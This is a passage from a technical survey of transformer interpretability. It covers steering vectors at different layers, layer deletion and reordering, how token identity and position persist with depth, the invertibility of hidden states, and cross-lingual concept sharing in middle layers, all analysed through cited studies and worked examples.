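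Transfer to later layers is the better test, because the skip path can't carry a vector backwards. Here the effect lasted for about four layers. Growth of 10% per layer would leave the vector at 68% of its relative size at layer 17, and the loss would be gradual, so growth alone doesn't easily explain a steep drop. Either the direction that carries the behaviour changed, or the later blocks no longer responded to the behaviour in any direction. Adding three vectors of equal length at a later layer, say 20, would separate these cases:

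| Layer 20's own vector | Layer 13's vector | Random vector | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Fails | The direction kept its effect |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Later blocks respond to a different direction |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Too late to change the behaviour |
| Works | Works | Works | Any disturbance has this effect |

In the sweep, later layers' own vectors also had less effect than layer 13's, which favours the third row. The cosines between vectors from different layers also favour it. They fell as the layers got farther apart, but more slowly in the second half of the model, so the direction seems to change least where steering stops working. The published cosines are for one behaviour, the preference for immediate rewards.

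In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-It. They then added a vector at one layer and recorded the difference between the residual stream with and without steering at every later layer.

In Qwen, the cosine between each token's shift and the average shift at the same layer was at least 0.8 one layer after the addition and never fell below 0.3. This cosine measures whether the vector has a consistent effect across tokens, not whether its direction persists across layers. If a layer turned every token's shift by 90 degrees in the same way, the cosine would be 1 even though the direction had changed completely.

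Sinii and colleagues also compared the shift with the vector they had trained for the later layer. The two were nearly at right angles, and more nearly so when the layers were farther apart. This may be a result of training rather than drift, because training only optimizes each vector for reward, and different layers may offer different ways to earn it. Even two vectors for the same purpose at the same layer can be nearly at right angles. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compares manually constructed vectors for an author's style with vectors that a trained model predicts. At layers 18 to 20, their cosines averaged between −0.03 and −0.05, while cosines between random vectors in that space have a standard deviation of 0.02. A low cosine between trained vectors from different layers is therefore weak evidence that any feature drifted.

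To look for alternative steering vectors at the same layers, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the original ones. Neither worked as well as the original. They conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms. However, by the end of Qwen's last layer, the average shifts caused by vectors from any two earlier layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, so two vectors can push the output in similar directions even if they point in different directions where they are added.

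### Why the middle often works best

There are three common explanations for why steering works best in the middle layers. The feature may not have formed in early layers, so a vector taken from them would be a poor estimate of it. In late layers, too few blocks may remain to act on the vector. Or the vector may be larger relative to the residual stream at some layers.

The effect of adding a vector can depend heavily on its size relative to the residual stream, because blocks read a normalized stream. Suppose a vector of norm 8 is at right angles to the stream. Adding it turns the stream by arctan(8/20), or about 22 degrees, at a layer where the stream has norm 20, but by only about 6 degrees at a layer where the stream has norm 80.

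*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by scaling the addition to the current activation:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. With α = 0.4, a vector at right angles to the stream turns it by 22 degrees at every layer. The angle is a sensible unit if, as Guda found in 18 models, behaviour depends on the direction of the stream's content rather than its magnitude. But equal angles needn't mean equal amounts of the feature. If the gap between positive and negative reviews is 10% of the stream's norm at one layer and 40% at another, α = 0.4 adds four times the natural gap at the first layer and exactly the natural gap at the second.

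Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiplier at every layer and warn that this may have skewed their choice of the best layer. Activations grow across layers, and difference-of-means vectors from later layers are often longer too. This corrects for part of the growth in a sweep, where each layer gets its own vector, but not in a transfer test, where a vector from one layer is added at another. Hundia and colleagues tuned the strength at each layer and still found large differences between layers, so the vector's size relative to the activations is unlikely to fully explain those differences.

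There is better evidence that a feature has to form before steering works well. In the smaller Llama 2 model, activations for refusing and complying answers separated suddenly between layers 9 and 10, shortly before the layers where steering worked best. GPT-2-XL may have responded at such early layers because a topic such as weddings is recognisable from individual words. Hundia and colleagues computed d′, a separation score much like Henry's, along the steering direction. Steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement, and trying the top three layers gave 97%. Robertson and colleagues measured the average cosine between the difference vectors from individual pairs of prompts, and found that steering was also more likely to work well at layers where these vectors pointed in similar directions.

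These scores come from activations alone, before any steering, so their success fits the idea that a clear direction must exist first. But Hundia and colleagues left out layers 0 to 9, where this idea would matter most. Their multiple-choice tests had only 50 questions per behaviour, so a result near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. Like probes, the activation scores can't show whether later blocks read the direction.

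In Panickssery and colleagues' transfer test, the vector from layer 13 worked well at some early layers, so steering can work there. Where an early layer's own vector does worse, the vector is more likely to be the cause than the layer. Repeating the test with additions in fixed proportion to the stream would rule out their larger relative size at early layers as an explanation.

Two other experiments suggest that steering fades in late layers because less of the network remains to act on it. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studied a model that answers questions about images, reports that vectors of the same size had less effect when added to the image positions in deeper layers. The vectors' size relative to the stream could explain this result on its own, so the paper also tests setting the entire stream at those positions to zero. Doing so in early layers ruined the model's descriptions,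 but after layer 12 it made almost no difference. This means later blocks made little use of anything at those positions, whatever its size or direction.

To isolate the contribution of a single block, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and added it either before or after the final block. The vector improved accuracy more when added before the block. When added after, it helped only about as much as the last layer's own vector. Adding it between the block's attention and feed-forward steps kept more than half the gain, so most of the useful processing took place in the feed-forward step.

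Adding a random vector of the same length tests whether the change in behaviour depends on this particular direction. In a test with two answers, a vector that only made the model's choice more random would move any score towards 50%. That could explain the hallucination result in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering at the layer with the highest d′ raised the score from 36% to 48%, but it can't explain Gemma's rise from 24% to 98%.

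The rise in the first part of the network seems to come mainly from the feature taking shape, and the later fall from there being fewer blocks left to use it. Relative size also shifts where the peak occurs. This account combines results from different models and behaviours, so the balance between the three causes may vary.

### Steering at several layers at once

Steering at several layers usually uses a separate vector for each layer, as in a sweep. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares seven arrangements: three single layers, three ranges of consecutive layers, and all layers together. It adds each vector at the layer it came from.

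Such comparisons have to account for the total amount added. Suppose the stream has norm 20 and we add a vector of length 2 at each of four neighbouring layers. One of these vectors alone turns the stream by 6 degrees. If all four point the same way and nothing cancels them, they add up to 8 and turn it by 22 degrees. If they are at right angles to one another, they add up to only 4 and turn it by 11 degrees. Steering at four layers could therefore beat steering at one just because it adds more, and by a larger margin when the direction stays the same across layers.

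Laptev and colleagues suppressed a physics theme in Gemma 2 2B, starting from ten SAE latents and using the matched latents in other layers. Suppressing these latents at every layer up to a chosen one worked better than suppressing them at a single layer, and depended less on finding the right strength. They scored each text for both the absence of the theme and coherence, so removing the theme by making the text incoherent would not have counted as success. When they suppressed the latents more strongly at a single layer, the best layer was earlier in the model. Promoting a theme at many layers strengthened it but could make the text less coherent.

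Laptev and colleagues suggest that several small changes disturb the stream less than one large change. Repeated suppression also removes the theme again if a later block rebuilds it. Both explanations could hold even if the suppressed latents pointed in a different direction at each layer. To measure how much the changes in direction matter, one could suppress the first layer's latents at every layer and compare the result with that of suppressing the matched latents.

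### Running layers in the wrong order

Steering changes the stream along one direction. Deleting or moving a layer instead gives later blocks an entire state from the wrong depth. For layers 10 to 12, the usual experiments look like this:

| Change | Order | What reaches the layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 11, 12 | Each layer reads the state it trained on |
| Delete layer 11 | 10, 12 | Layer 12 reads a state without layer 11's write |
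| Swap layers 11 and 12 | 10, 12, 11 | Layer 12 reads a state from one layer too early, and layer 11 reads one that already includes layer 12's write |
| Repeat layer 11 | 10, 11, 11, 12 | Layer 11 reads a state that already includes its own write |
| Run all three in parallel | 10, 11 and 12 together | All three read the state after layer 9, and their writes add up |

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones without retraining the models. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) compares the middle layers to painters who take turns on one canvas. It reports that one can reorder these layers "without complete catastrophe", or even run them all in parallel.

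A model could pass these tests even if its features drift, so they are weak evidence that the middle layers share a frame, although a layer can apparently work on a state meant for its neighbour. If a layer's write is a tenth as long as the stream, deleting the layer turns the next layer's input by at most 6 degrees. If feature directions turned by Oskin's 29 degrees per layer, a block given a state from one layer too early would still receive 87% (cos 29°) of each feature along the direction it reads. The loss would be larger after three layers, so moving a state across many layers tests for a common frame much better than deleting a layer or swapping neighbours.

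Reordering experiments are harder to interpret when they fail, though. If layer 12 needs something that layer 11 computes, running layer 12 first will hurt performance even if both layers represent every feature in the same direction. Success is ambiguous too, because a moved layer may write nothing useful and the model may cope without it. Lad and colleagues' range of 72 to 95% covers both deletions and swaps, so it doesn't show whether swapped layers still contribute. If swapping two layers hurts less than deleting both, the swapped layers must still compute something useful from states they don't normally receive, which would be evidence that they share feature directions.

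Another control replaces the vector that a deleted layer would have added to the residual stream with a random vector of the same length. If the model performs equally well in both cases, the deletion mainly shows that the model tolerates small disturbances. That tolerance depends on direction, as Oskin's turns towards the output directions showed. The greater robustness of deeper models would fit both a smaller change to the stream at each layer and slower drift from layer to layer.

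Lad and colleagues propose, based on eight models, that layers fall into four stages. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into larger units, and the layers after them build up features of the task and of the things the text mentions. About halfway through, the representations start to align more with the vocabulary, and the last layer removes features that would add noise to the prediction. If so, directions could keep their meaning within a stage and still change meaning between stages. Swapping neighbouring layers would rarely reveal such a change, because most neighbours belong to the same stage.

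The first layer is a clear exception. Belrose and colleagues deleted one layer at a time and found that only the first was crucial, while deleting any other made the model's predictions almost imperceptibly worse. Veit and colleagues (2016) had seen the same pattern in image networks with skip connections, but networks without them did not tolerate deletions. Without the first layer, the second receives the bare token embeddings. In GPT-2, the first layer adds a vector much larger than those embeddings, so removing it leaves very little of what later layers normally receive. The first layer could therefore be crucial because of how much it adds, even if it doesn't change the directions of existing features.

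Deleting the last layer is the same as applying the logit lens to the layer before it, since the unembedding is then applied directly to that layer's state. The mild effect of deleting it fits the close agreement between lenses in the last few layers. But a vector can still act differently at the last layer than at others. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shift that the last layer's steering vector caused in the final state had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the shifts from other layers. That vector mainly raised the probability of starting the answer with "To". Adding this word to the end of each prompt, without steering, gave about three quarters of the vector's gain in accuracy.

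## What happens to token identity and position with depth

Most of the directions in these experiments are estimates, and errors in an estimate can look like drift. Token identity and position don't have this problem, at least at the start of the network, because their vectors can be read directly from the model's weights. Each token enters the residual stream as a row of the embedding matrix, and some models add a vector for the token's position in the text. Researchers can then measure what later layers do to these vectors.

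Three measures are available, and they can give very different answers:

- The cosine between a layer's vector and the token's original embedding shows how closely the stream still points in the starting direction.
- The accuracy of a readout shows how often a linear map or a nearest-neighbour lookup identifies the token from that layer's vector.
- Exact recoverability asks whether any function, however complicated, could identify the token.

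### Two ways to reach a cosine of 0.2

Suppose a token's embedding e has length 1, and later layers add 4.9v, where v is a unit vector at right angles to e. The residual stream is now e + 4.9v, with norm 5. Its cosine with e has fallen from 1 to 0.2, although the embedding is still fully present. Suppose instead that later layers write −0.8e and add 0.98v. The stream is then 0.2e + 0.98v, with norm 1. The cosine is again 0.2, but this time the layers have removed four fifths of the embedding.

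Dividing e + 4.9v by its norm gives 0.2e + 0.98v, so later blocks, which read a normalized stream, receive the same input from dilution as from cancellation. But dilution shrinks every early write's share of the stream by the same factor, while cancellation can remove the token's embedding and leave its position embedding intact.

Multiplying the cosine by the stream's norm distinguishes dilution from cancellation. The product is the stream's component along e, which is 1 after dilution and 0.2 after cancellation. In a real model, the added content is never exactly at right angles to e, so a fair test averages this component over many occurrences of the token and subtracts the average for other tokens. The same calculation on what each block adds to the stream shows which blocks cancel the embedding.

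Later layers can also move a token's identity to another direction, u:

| What later layers do to the embedding | Cosine with e | Amount along e | Linear readout | Any function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilute it | 0.2 | 1 | Works | Works |
| Cancel most of it | 0.2 | 0.2 | Works | Works |
| Cancel it and write a copy along u | 0 | 0 | Works if refitted | Works |
| Cancel it and write a copy along u or −u, depending on context | 0 | 0 | Unreliable | Works |

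In a hypothetical example of the last row, two tokens, A and B, are equally common in news and in fiction. In news the model writes u for A and −u for B, and in fiction it does the reverse. It also records the type of text along another direction. A linear readout can identify the token correctly in at most three of the four combinations of token and text type, but a function that first checks the type of text can identify it in all four.

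### What different training objectives keep

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested how well tokens can be identified from their vectors in BERT, a 12-layer model trained partly to fill in masked words. At each layer, they took a token's vector and looked for the closest input embedding in the same sentence. This worked well up to layer 4, then got steadily less accurate. When they first trained a linear map from the layer's vectors to the input embeddings, the lookup still identified 93% of tokens at the last layer.

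The task was easier than it sounds because sentences averaged only 58 tokens. The input embeddings also included position, so a map could have identified the right token partly by its position. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3, which makes reliance on position less likely in late layers.

They also applied each layer's map to the other layers. The map from layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. The map from layer 12 identified 94% at its own layer, and its accuracy rose almost steadily toward the earlier layers. The success of the layer 12 map is evidence against their conclusion that the nature of token identity changes with depth. If layer 12 carried identity only in new directions, its map should have failed at layer 1, where those directions would not yet carry identity.

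This pattern could occur if the identity signal stays intact while later layers add new content on top of it. Suppose identity is +1 or −1 along a direction u at every layer, and later layers add the same random amount along both u and a second direction v. A readout fitted at the last layer subtracts the amount along v from the amount along u, which cancels the random part. It also works at the first layer, where the amount along v is zero. A readout fitted at the first layer uses only u, so it becomes unreliable once later layers add the random amount.

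A token's identity can also remain readable from the vector at its position when other tokens have more influence on that vector. Brunner and colleagues used derivatives to estimate how much each input token contributed to a later vector. The median contribution of the token at the same position was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the token at the same position in 30% of cases.

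How much information about a token's identity a model keeps with depth depends on its training objective. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained six-layer models of the same design to predict the next token, fill in masked tokens or translate. They grouped vectors into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much a vector's cluster reveals about its input token. This information fell with depth in the next-token model and less sharply in the translation model. In the masked-token model, it fell and then rose again in the top two layers.

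The rise doesn't mean that the original embedding survived, because the top layers predicted the token from its context. When Voita and colleagues replaced some input tokens at random, so that the input differed from the correct answer, information about the input fell with depth while information about the answer rose. Some of BERT's 93% could likewise come from prediction. The falls are ambiguous too. Clusters mostly reflect the largest components of the vectors, so dilution alone could lower the estimate.

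### Erasure in words of several tokens

Language models split uncommon words into pieces that may mean nothing on their own. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into four tokens, none of which means north or east. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe used a single vector to predict the current token, the next token, or one of the previous three.

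Feucht and colleagues tested the probes on 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b had completed correctly. At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy at identifying the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in early layers. The same drop occurred at the last tokens of ordinary multi-token words, but not at earlier tokens of the names. They call the effect erasure and interpret it as a trace of the model combining the pieces into one unit of meaning.

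They also used it to search for such units, scoring each sequence by how far the probability of the correct tokens falls between layers 1 and 9. The score adds the falls for tokens inside the sequence and subtracts those for tokens outside it. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the search found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. For Llama-3-8b, it found about 900, and only 5% were multi-token words or names. The search also missed most of the words and names in the text, so erasure is at best a partial sign of this process.

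This test can indicate erasure even if no block cancelled the embedding. One probe serves all tokens at a layer, so it could fail at the ends of names because blocks write a lot of new content there, or because identity has moved to a direction that other tokens don't use. Feucht and colleagues found no sign that imbalances in the training data caused the drop in probe accuracy. Training a probe only on the last tokens of words and names would show whether identity is still linearly readable there. Measuring the component along the original embeddings would show whether the embedding was cancelled.

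### Every prompt leaves a different state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that the information is never lost. Their theorem covers models in which each position reads only itself and earlier positions, and whose components are smooth. If the initial weights are random and training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, then with probability one, any two different prompts give different last-layer vectors at their last tokens. The proof has four steps:

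1. For two given prompts, the squared distance between their last vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts.
3. Random initial weights fall in a set without volume with probability zero, and gradient steps can't squeeze a region that has volume into a set that has none.
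4. The context window is finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the result holds for all of them at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues made about 5 billion pairwise comparisons among 100,000 prompts and found no two identical vectors at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors grew from 0.001 after layer 1 to 0.620 after the last layer. Much of that growth probably comes from the increasing norm of the residual stream. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the theorem to individual layers and found that such distances stayed roughly stable with depth after rescaling for norm.

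Nikolaou and colleagues also built SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the vectors at all positions of one layer. Working from left to right, it runs the model on the tokens recovered so far plus a candidate token, and keeps the candidate whose vector matches the one given for that position. In a test on GPT-2 small, it recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average. Recovering a prompt efficiently from the last vector alone remains an open problem.

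Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, instead used gradients to search for each token's embedding, and chose an actual token only at the end. From GPT-2's last layer they recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more search steps and a longer list of candidates. Most errors were common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. These failures therefore seem to come from the search, not from information missing from the hidden states.

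The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but actual models have limited precision. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. Specifying one of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, and some long prompts must share a last vector. SIPIT avoids this limit because it uses a vector for every token. Von Strauss found no identical vectors at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

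*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) gives evidence that the differences between vectors are also large enough to matter to the model. Bell added noise to vectors at a single layer, and an attacker who knew the statistics of the noise tried to pick the right prompt from a list. None of 1,536 kinds of noise hid the prompt moderately well while leaving the model's predictions moderately accurate. Picking from a list is easier than reconstructing a text, however. The differences between prompts also weren't confined to a few directions. In ten models, the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive contained about as much of the distance between prompts as 128 random directions would.

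None of this conflicts with the drop in accuracy of Feucht and colleagues' probes. SIPIT doesn't recover tokens by reading along a direction, and by the time it reaches "Wars" it has already recovered "Star" from the previous position. The theorem implies that the vector at "Wars" determines both tokens, but not that a linear probe can find them. Nikolaou and colleagues say that a probe's failure isn't due to missing information. The embedding's direction may instead have drifted, or the model may now encode the token's identity in a direction that depends on context. Perfect recovery confirms the last column of the table but doesn't rule out any row.

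### Position with and without a position vector

GPT-2 and BERT learn a vector p for each position and add it to the token's embedding, so the stream starts as e + p. The three measures apply to p as they do to e. Voita and colleagues' models also start with this kind of sum. For each of many occurrences of a word, they found the five other occurrences with the most similar vectors at each layer and measured how far their positions in their sentences were from its own. This distance grew with depth in the next-token and masked-token models, so position had less influence on which vectors were similar. The distance grew much less in the translation model, and a plot of its last layer still showed vectors ordered by position. As with the clusters, dilution could explain position's weaker influence without any cancellation.

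Many recent models, including Llama, use rotary encoding instead. Inside each attention head, it rotates the query (a vector computed from the attending token) and the key (a vector computed from the token being attended to) by angles proportional to their positions. A query at position m is rotated by mθ and a key at position n by nθ, so the rotations affect their dot product only through the difference, (m − n)θ. Because rotary encoding adds nothing to the residual stream, a given token has the same vector at every position before the first attention block, and no readout can recover its position from that vector.

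Attention can write position into the residual stream. Suppose every text begins with a special marker, and a head attends equally to all positions so far. If the head copies a unit vector s from the marker and nothing along s from other tokens, it writes s/t at position t. The amount along s is 0.5 at position 2, 0.1 at position 10 and 0.01 at position 100. A readout can easily separate positions 2 and 3, where the amounts differ by 0.17, but the amounts at positions 100 and 101 differ by 0.0001.

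Position should therefore be fully readable at the start in models with learned position vectors, whereas in models with rotary encoding, readout accuracy should start at chance and can rise only after attention has acted. Researchers could measure this by placing the same token at many positions in unrelated texts, fitting a position readout at each layer, and applying each readout to the other layers. Rotary models have no position embedding to compare with, so a test of whether a position direction survives across layers has to start from what the attention head wrote.

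A rotary model can also use position without storing it. In Llama, Feucht and colleagues' probes could identify the preceding tokens in many words and names from layer 1 hidden states. A token's own embedding contains nothing about its neighbours, so attention must have copied this information from the right earlier positions. The model may therefore still use word order when a position probe fails.

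A rotary model without a start marker has no position information when the prompt repeats a single token. Every position starts with the same vector, so attention averages identical content and writes the same result everywhere, whatever its weights. Two repetitions and three therefore give the same last vector at every layer, and the prompt's length can't be recovered from it. The proof sketch by Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it separates prompts of different lengths by choosing weights that reduce the last vector to the token's embedding plus a position embedding, which a rotary model doesn't have. Adding a start marker, as Llama normally does, removes the case.

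## Concepts shared across languages in the middle layers

The English "flower", the French "fleur" and the Chinese "花" enter the residual stream as different token embeddings, and a model must output different tokens to write them. Many researchers think the layers in between represent all three similarly. On this three-stage account, early layers turn the words of each language into concepts, middle layers work with the concepts, and late layers turn the result into words of the output language. If so, a concept's directions in two languages should be similar in the middle layers and different in the early and late layers.

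That prediction compares languages at a single layer, so evidence for a shared middle isn't automatically evidence for persistence.

### English on the way to Chinese

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They gave it three tasks in other languages: translating a word, repeating a word, and filling a gap in a sentence. A translation prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and ended with a fifth French word, such as "fleur". For the Chinese tests, they chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English. They applied the logit lens at every layer and compared the probability of the correct Chinese word with that of its English equivalent.

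In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, then fell as the Chinese word's probability overtook it and spiked in the last five layers. In the 80-layer model, the lens's predictions on the translation task were almost uniform up to layer 40. English was more probable from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese was more probable after that.

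Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They don't conclude that the model translates into English first. They measured how closely the vectors align with the output directions of the whole vocabulary, compared with how closely those directions align with one another. This measure stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, which means that the lens can't detect much of the middle-layer content.

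The vocabulary may also contribute to the detour. On the repetition task, Chinese rose at least as early as English, whereas English rose before most other languages. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

### Moving a concept without its language

The logit lens only reads vectors. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to find out what the model does with them. They ran Llama 2 7B on pairs of prompts, for example one that translates "book" from German to Italian and one that translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token of the first prompt into the second, at one layer at a time:

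| Layer of the copy | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

By layer 12, the last token's vector specifies the output language but not yet the concept, which later blocks take from the word being translated. Copying the vector into another prompt at this layer therefore changes only the output language. From about layer 17, the vector also contains the concept. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recall facts, so the order depends on the task.

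Concept and language could arrive at different layers and still use the same directions. In another experiment, Dumas and colleagues replaced the vectors at the word to be translated, from a chosen layer upwards, with an average over five prompts that contained the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each language had its own unrelated vector for "book", the average would contain only a fifth of each, but it made the correct Chinese translation more likely than a vector from a single prompt did. Averaging over prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such gain, so ordinary noise reduction doesn't explain the result.

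Averaging across languages also helped in the other models tested, including Aya 23 8B, which was trained to be multilingual. Llama 2 could also write a definition from an averaged vector, and it did so about as well as from a direct prompt, or better.

### A hub for code and images too

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea beyond human languages in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They proposed that a model maps inputs with similar meanings to nearby vectors, whether the inputs are text, code, arithmetic, images or sound. The name comes from a theory that one region of the human brain combines information from different senses.

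One study compared how Llama 2, Llama 3, the mainly Chinese Baichuan-2 and the more evenly multilingual BLOOM represent 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. In all four models, the similarity between translations, minus the average similarity between sentences that don't match, was greatest in the middle layers.

Their lens readings resembled those of Wendler and colleagues, but came from ordinary text. When Llama 3 processed Chinese Wikipedia, the English translation of the next token was more likely than the Chinese token itself from layer 17 to layer 31. In Llama 2's middle layers, the English word "and" was more likely after a comma in a Python list than the token that actually followed.

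Wu and colleagues also intervened in the middle layers. They steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text in Llama 3 with the difference between the vectors for "Good" and "Bad", and this worked about as well as using words from the text's own language. In sums such as "4=1+3", they added a vector built from English number words to turn the 3 into a 2. At the best steering strength, the models wrote "4=1+2+1" or its equivalent in over 90% of cases. Later layers evidently used the new number, since the models added the missing amount to keep the equation correct.

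### Features that fire on translations

In 2025, Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same core features for smallness and opposites were active and led to a feature for largeness, and the model answered in the language of the question. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt, although the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength.

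To measure how much is shared at each depth, they recorded which features fired anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation, then divided the number active in both by the number active in either. If 200 features fire on each version and 100 of them fire on both, the overlap is 100/300, or 33%. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. Overlap was low at the beginning and end of the network and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly for pairs that don't share an alphabet (English and Chinese, French and Chinese).

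In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on different mixtures of languages. These models also used very similar features across languages, with language-specific decoding in later layers.

*Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* reports a different pattern in Gemma 2 2B. Using SAEs and five languages, it finds that shared features dominate the early layers, while the middle layers contain a mixture. But the sharing in early layers may not reflect shared concepts. Balagansky and colleagues suggested that early-layer latents in the same model may respond to several unrelated things. Such a latent could fire for a different reason in each language and still count as shared.

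### English or neutral concepts?

Researchers disagree about whether the concepts shared in the middle layers are tied to English. *LinguaMap (2026)* cites Wendler and colleagues as evidence that models reason in English-based spaces, a stronger claim than Wendler and colleagues make. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis (2025)* likewise describes other languages as joining an English space. According to *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language (2025)*, Schut and colleagues found that representations align more closely with English even when the input is in another language. The alternative view is that the concepts belong to no language, and the decoder maps them to English words because English dominated its training.

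The logit lens can't distinguish between these views. Let c be a unit vector for the concept of a flower, and let e and z be unit vectors for English and Chinese output, all orthogonal to each other. Suppose the unembedding vector is 0.8c + 0.6e for "flower" and 0.5c + 0.87z for "花". A language-neutral middle-layer vector, c, then scores 0.8 for "flower" and 0.5 for "花". A vector that also has an English component, c + e, scores 1.4 and 0.5. The lens gives "flower" in both cases.

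The other tests separate the two views less well than one might expect:

| Test | If the middle is English | If the middle is neutral | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average a concept over languages | Works, because every version is already English | Works, because the versions share a concept | Translation improves |
| Steer with another language's vector | English works at least as well as the text's language | Either language works | English works about as well |
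| Train mostly on Chinese | Chinese replaces English as the pivot | The lens gives Chinese names | Baichuan-2's middle layers decode to Chinese |
| Train on a balanced mixture | No obvious pivot, so less reason to share | Sharing continues without a dominant language | BLOOM's translations stay similar, with no clear latent language |

Dumas and colleagues' averaging test rules out a separate, unrelated vector for each language, but not a pivot through English. The results from Baichuan-2 rule out only the idea that English is special. BLOOM provides better evidence for language-neutral concepts, because its languages share middle-layer representations that don't seem to correspond to words in any language. But the logit lens generally works poorly on BLOOM, so it could have missed a language that the model uses internally.

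Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much the answer depends on the method. They studied up to 12 models and 27 languages, using the logit lens, the tuned lens and a method that doesn't use the decoder. The third method fits a Gaussian to each language's vectors at every layer, then estimates which Gaussian a new vector most likely came from.

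On exam questions in languages other than English, the logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the tuned lens and the Gaussian method did, and those two favoured the language of the question. This is unsurprising for the tuned lens, since it is trained to match the final output. The Gaussian method has its own bias, because it can favour the input language as long as any trace of that language remains in the residual stream.

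The decoder accounted for only part of the English, though. By the Gaussian method, many vectors in Aya 23 temporarily resembled English ones more than those of their own language. In Apertus, one of the most multilingual models in the study, when vectors resembled those of another language, that language was almost never English. The logit lens also showed less English in Aya 23 and Apertus than in Llama 2 on a translation task where English was neither the source nor the target. Bayazit and colleagues studied only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and didn't intervene on them, so their results don't show which method best reflects the models' computation.

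Translation into English can't explain the words found in the middle layers of one audio model. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM? (2026)* applies a lens to these layers as the model processes English prompts and clips. Of the top readings that were real words, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese. On a music clip, the word for music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. The paper denies that the Chinese readings come from the lens's known bias towards common Chinese, Japanese and Korean tokens.

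The connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku best explain why English still appears so often. The shared features for largeness had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages, which depended more on additional language-specific features. English is therefore the default for expressing these multilingual concepts. This fits the neutral case in the example, where c alone favours "flower". However, the detailed evidence comes from a few simple prompts in one model.

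### Language stays readable

A model can represent a concept similarly across languages and still encode which language the text is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, averaged the token vectors in each sentence at all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. They used 400,000 sentences, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and compared every sentence's vector with the average for each language. At layers 1, 8 and 16, about 99% of the Spanish and Portuguese sentences were closest to their own language's average. A classifier for about 200 languages also worked at every layer, with a macro F1 of 0.91 at the first layer and 0.88 to 0.90 at most of the others.

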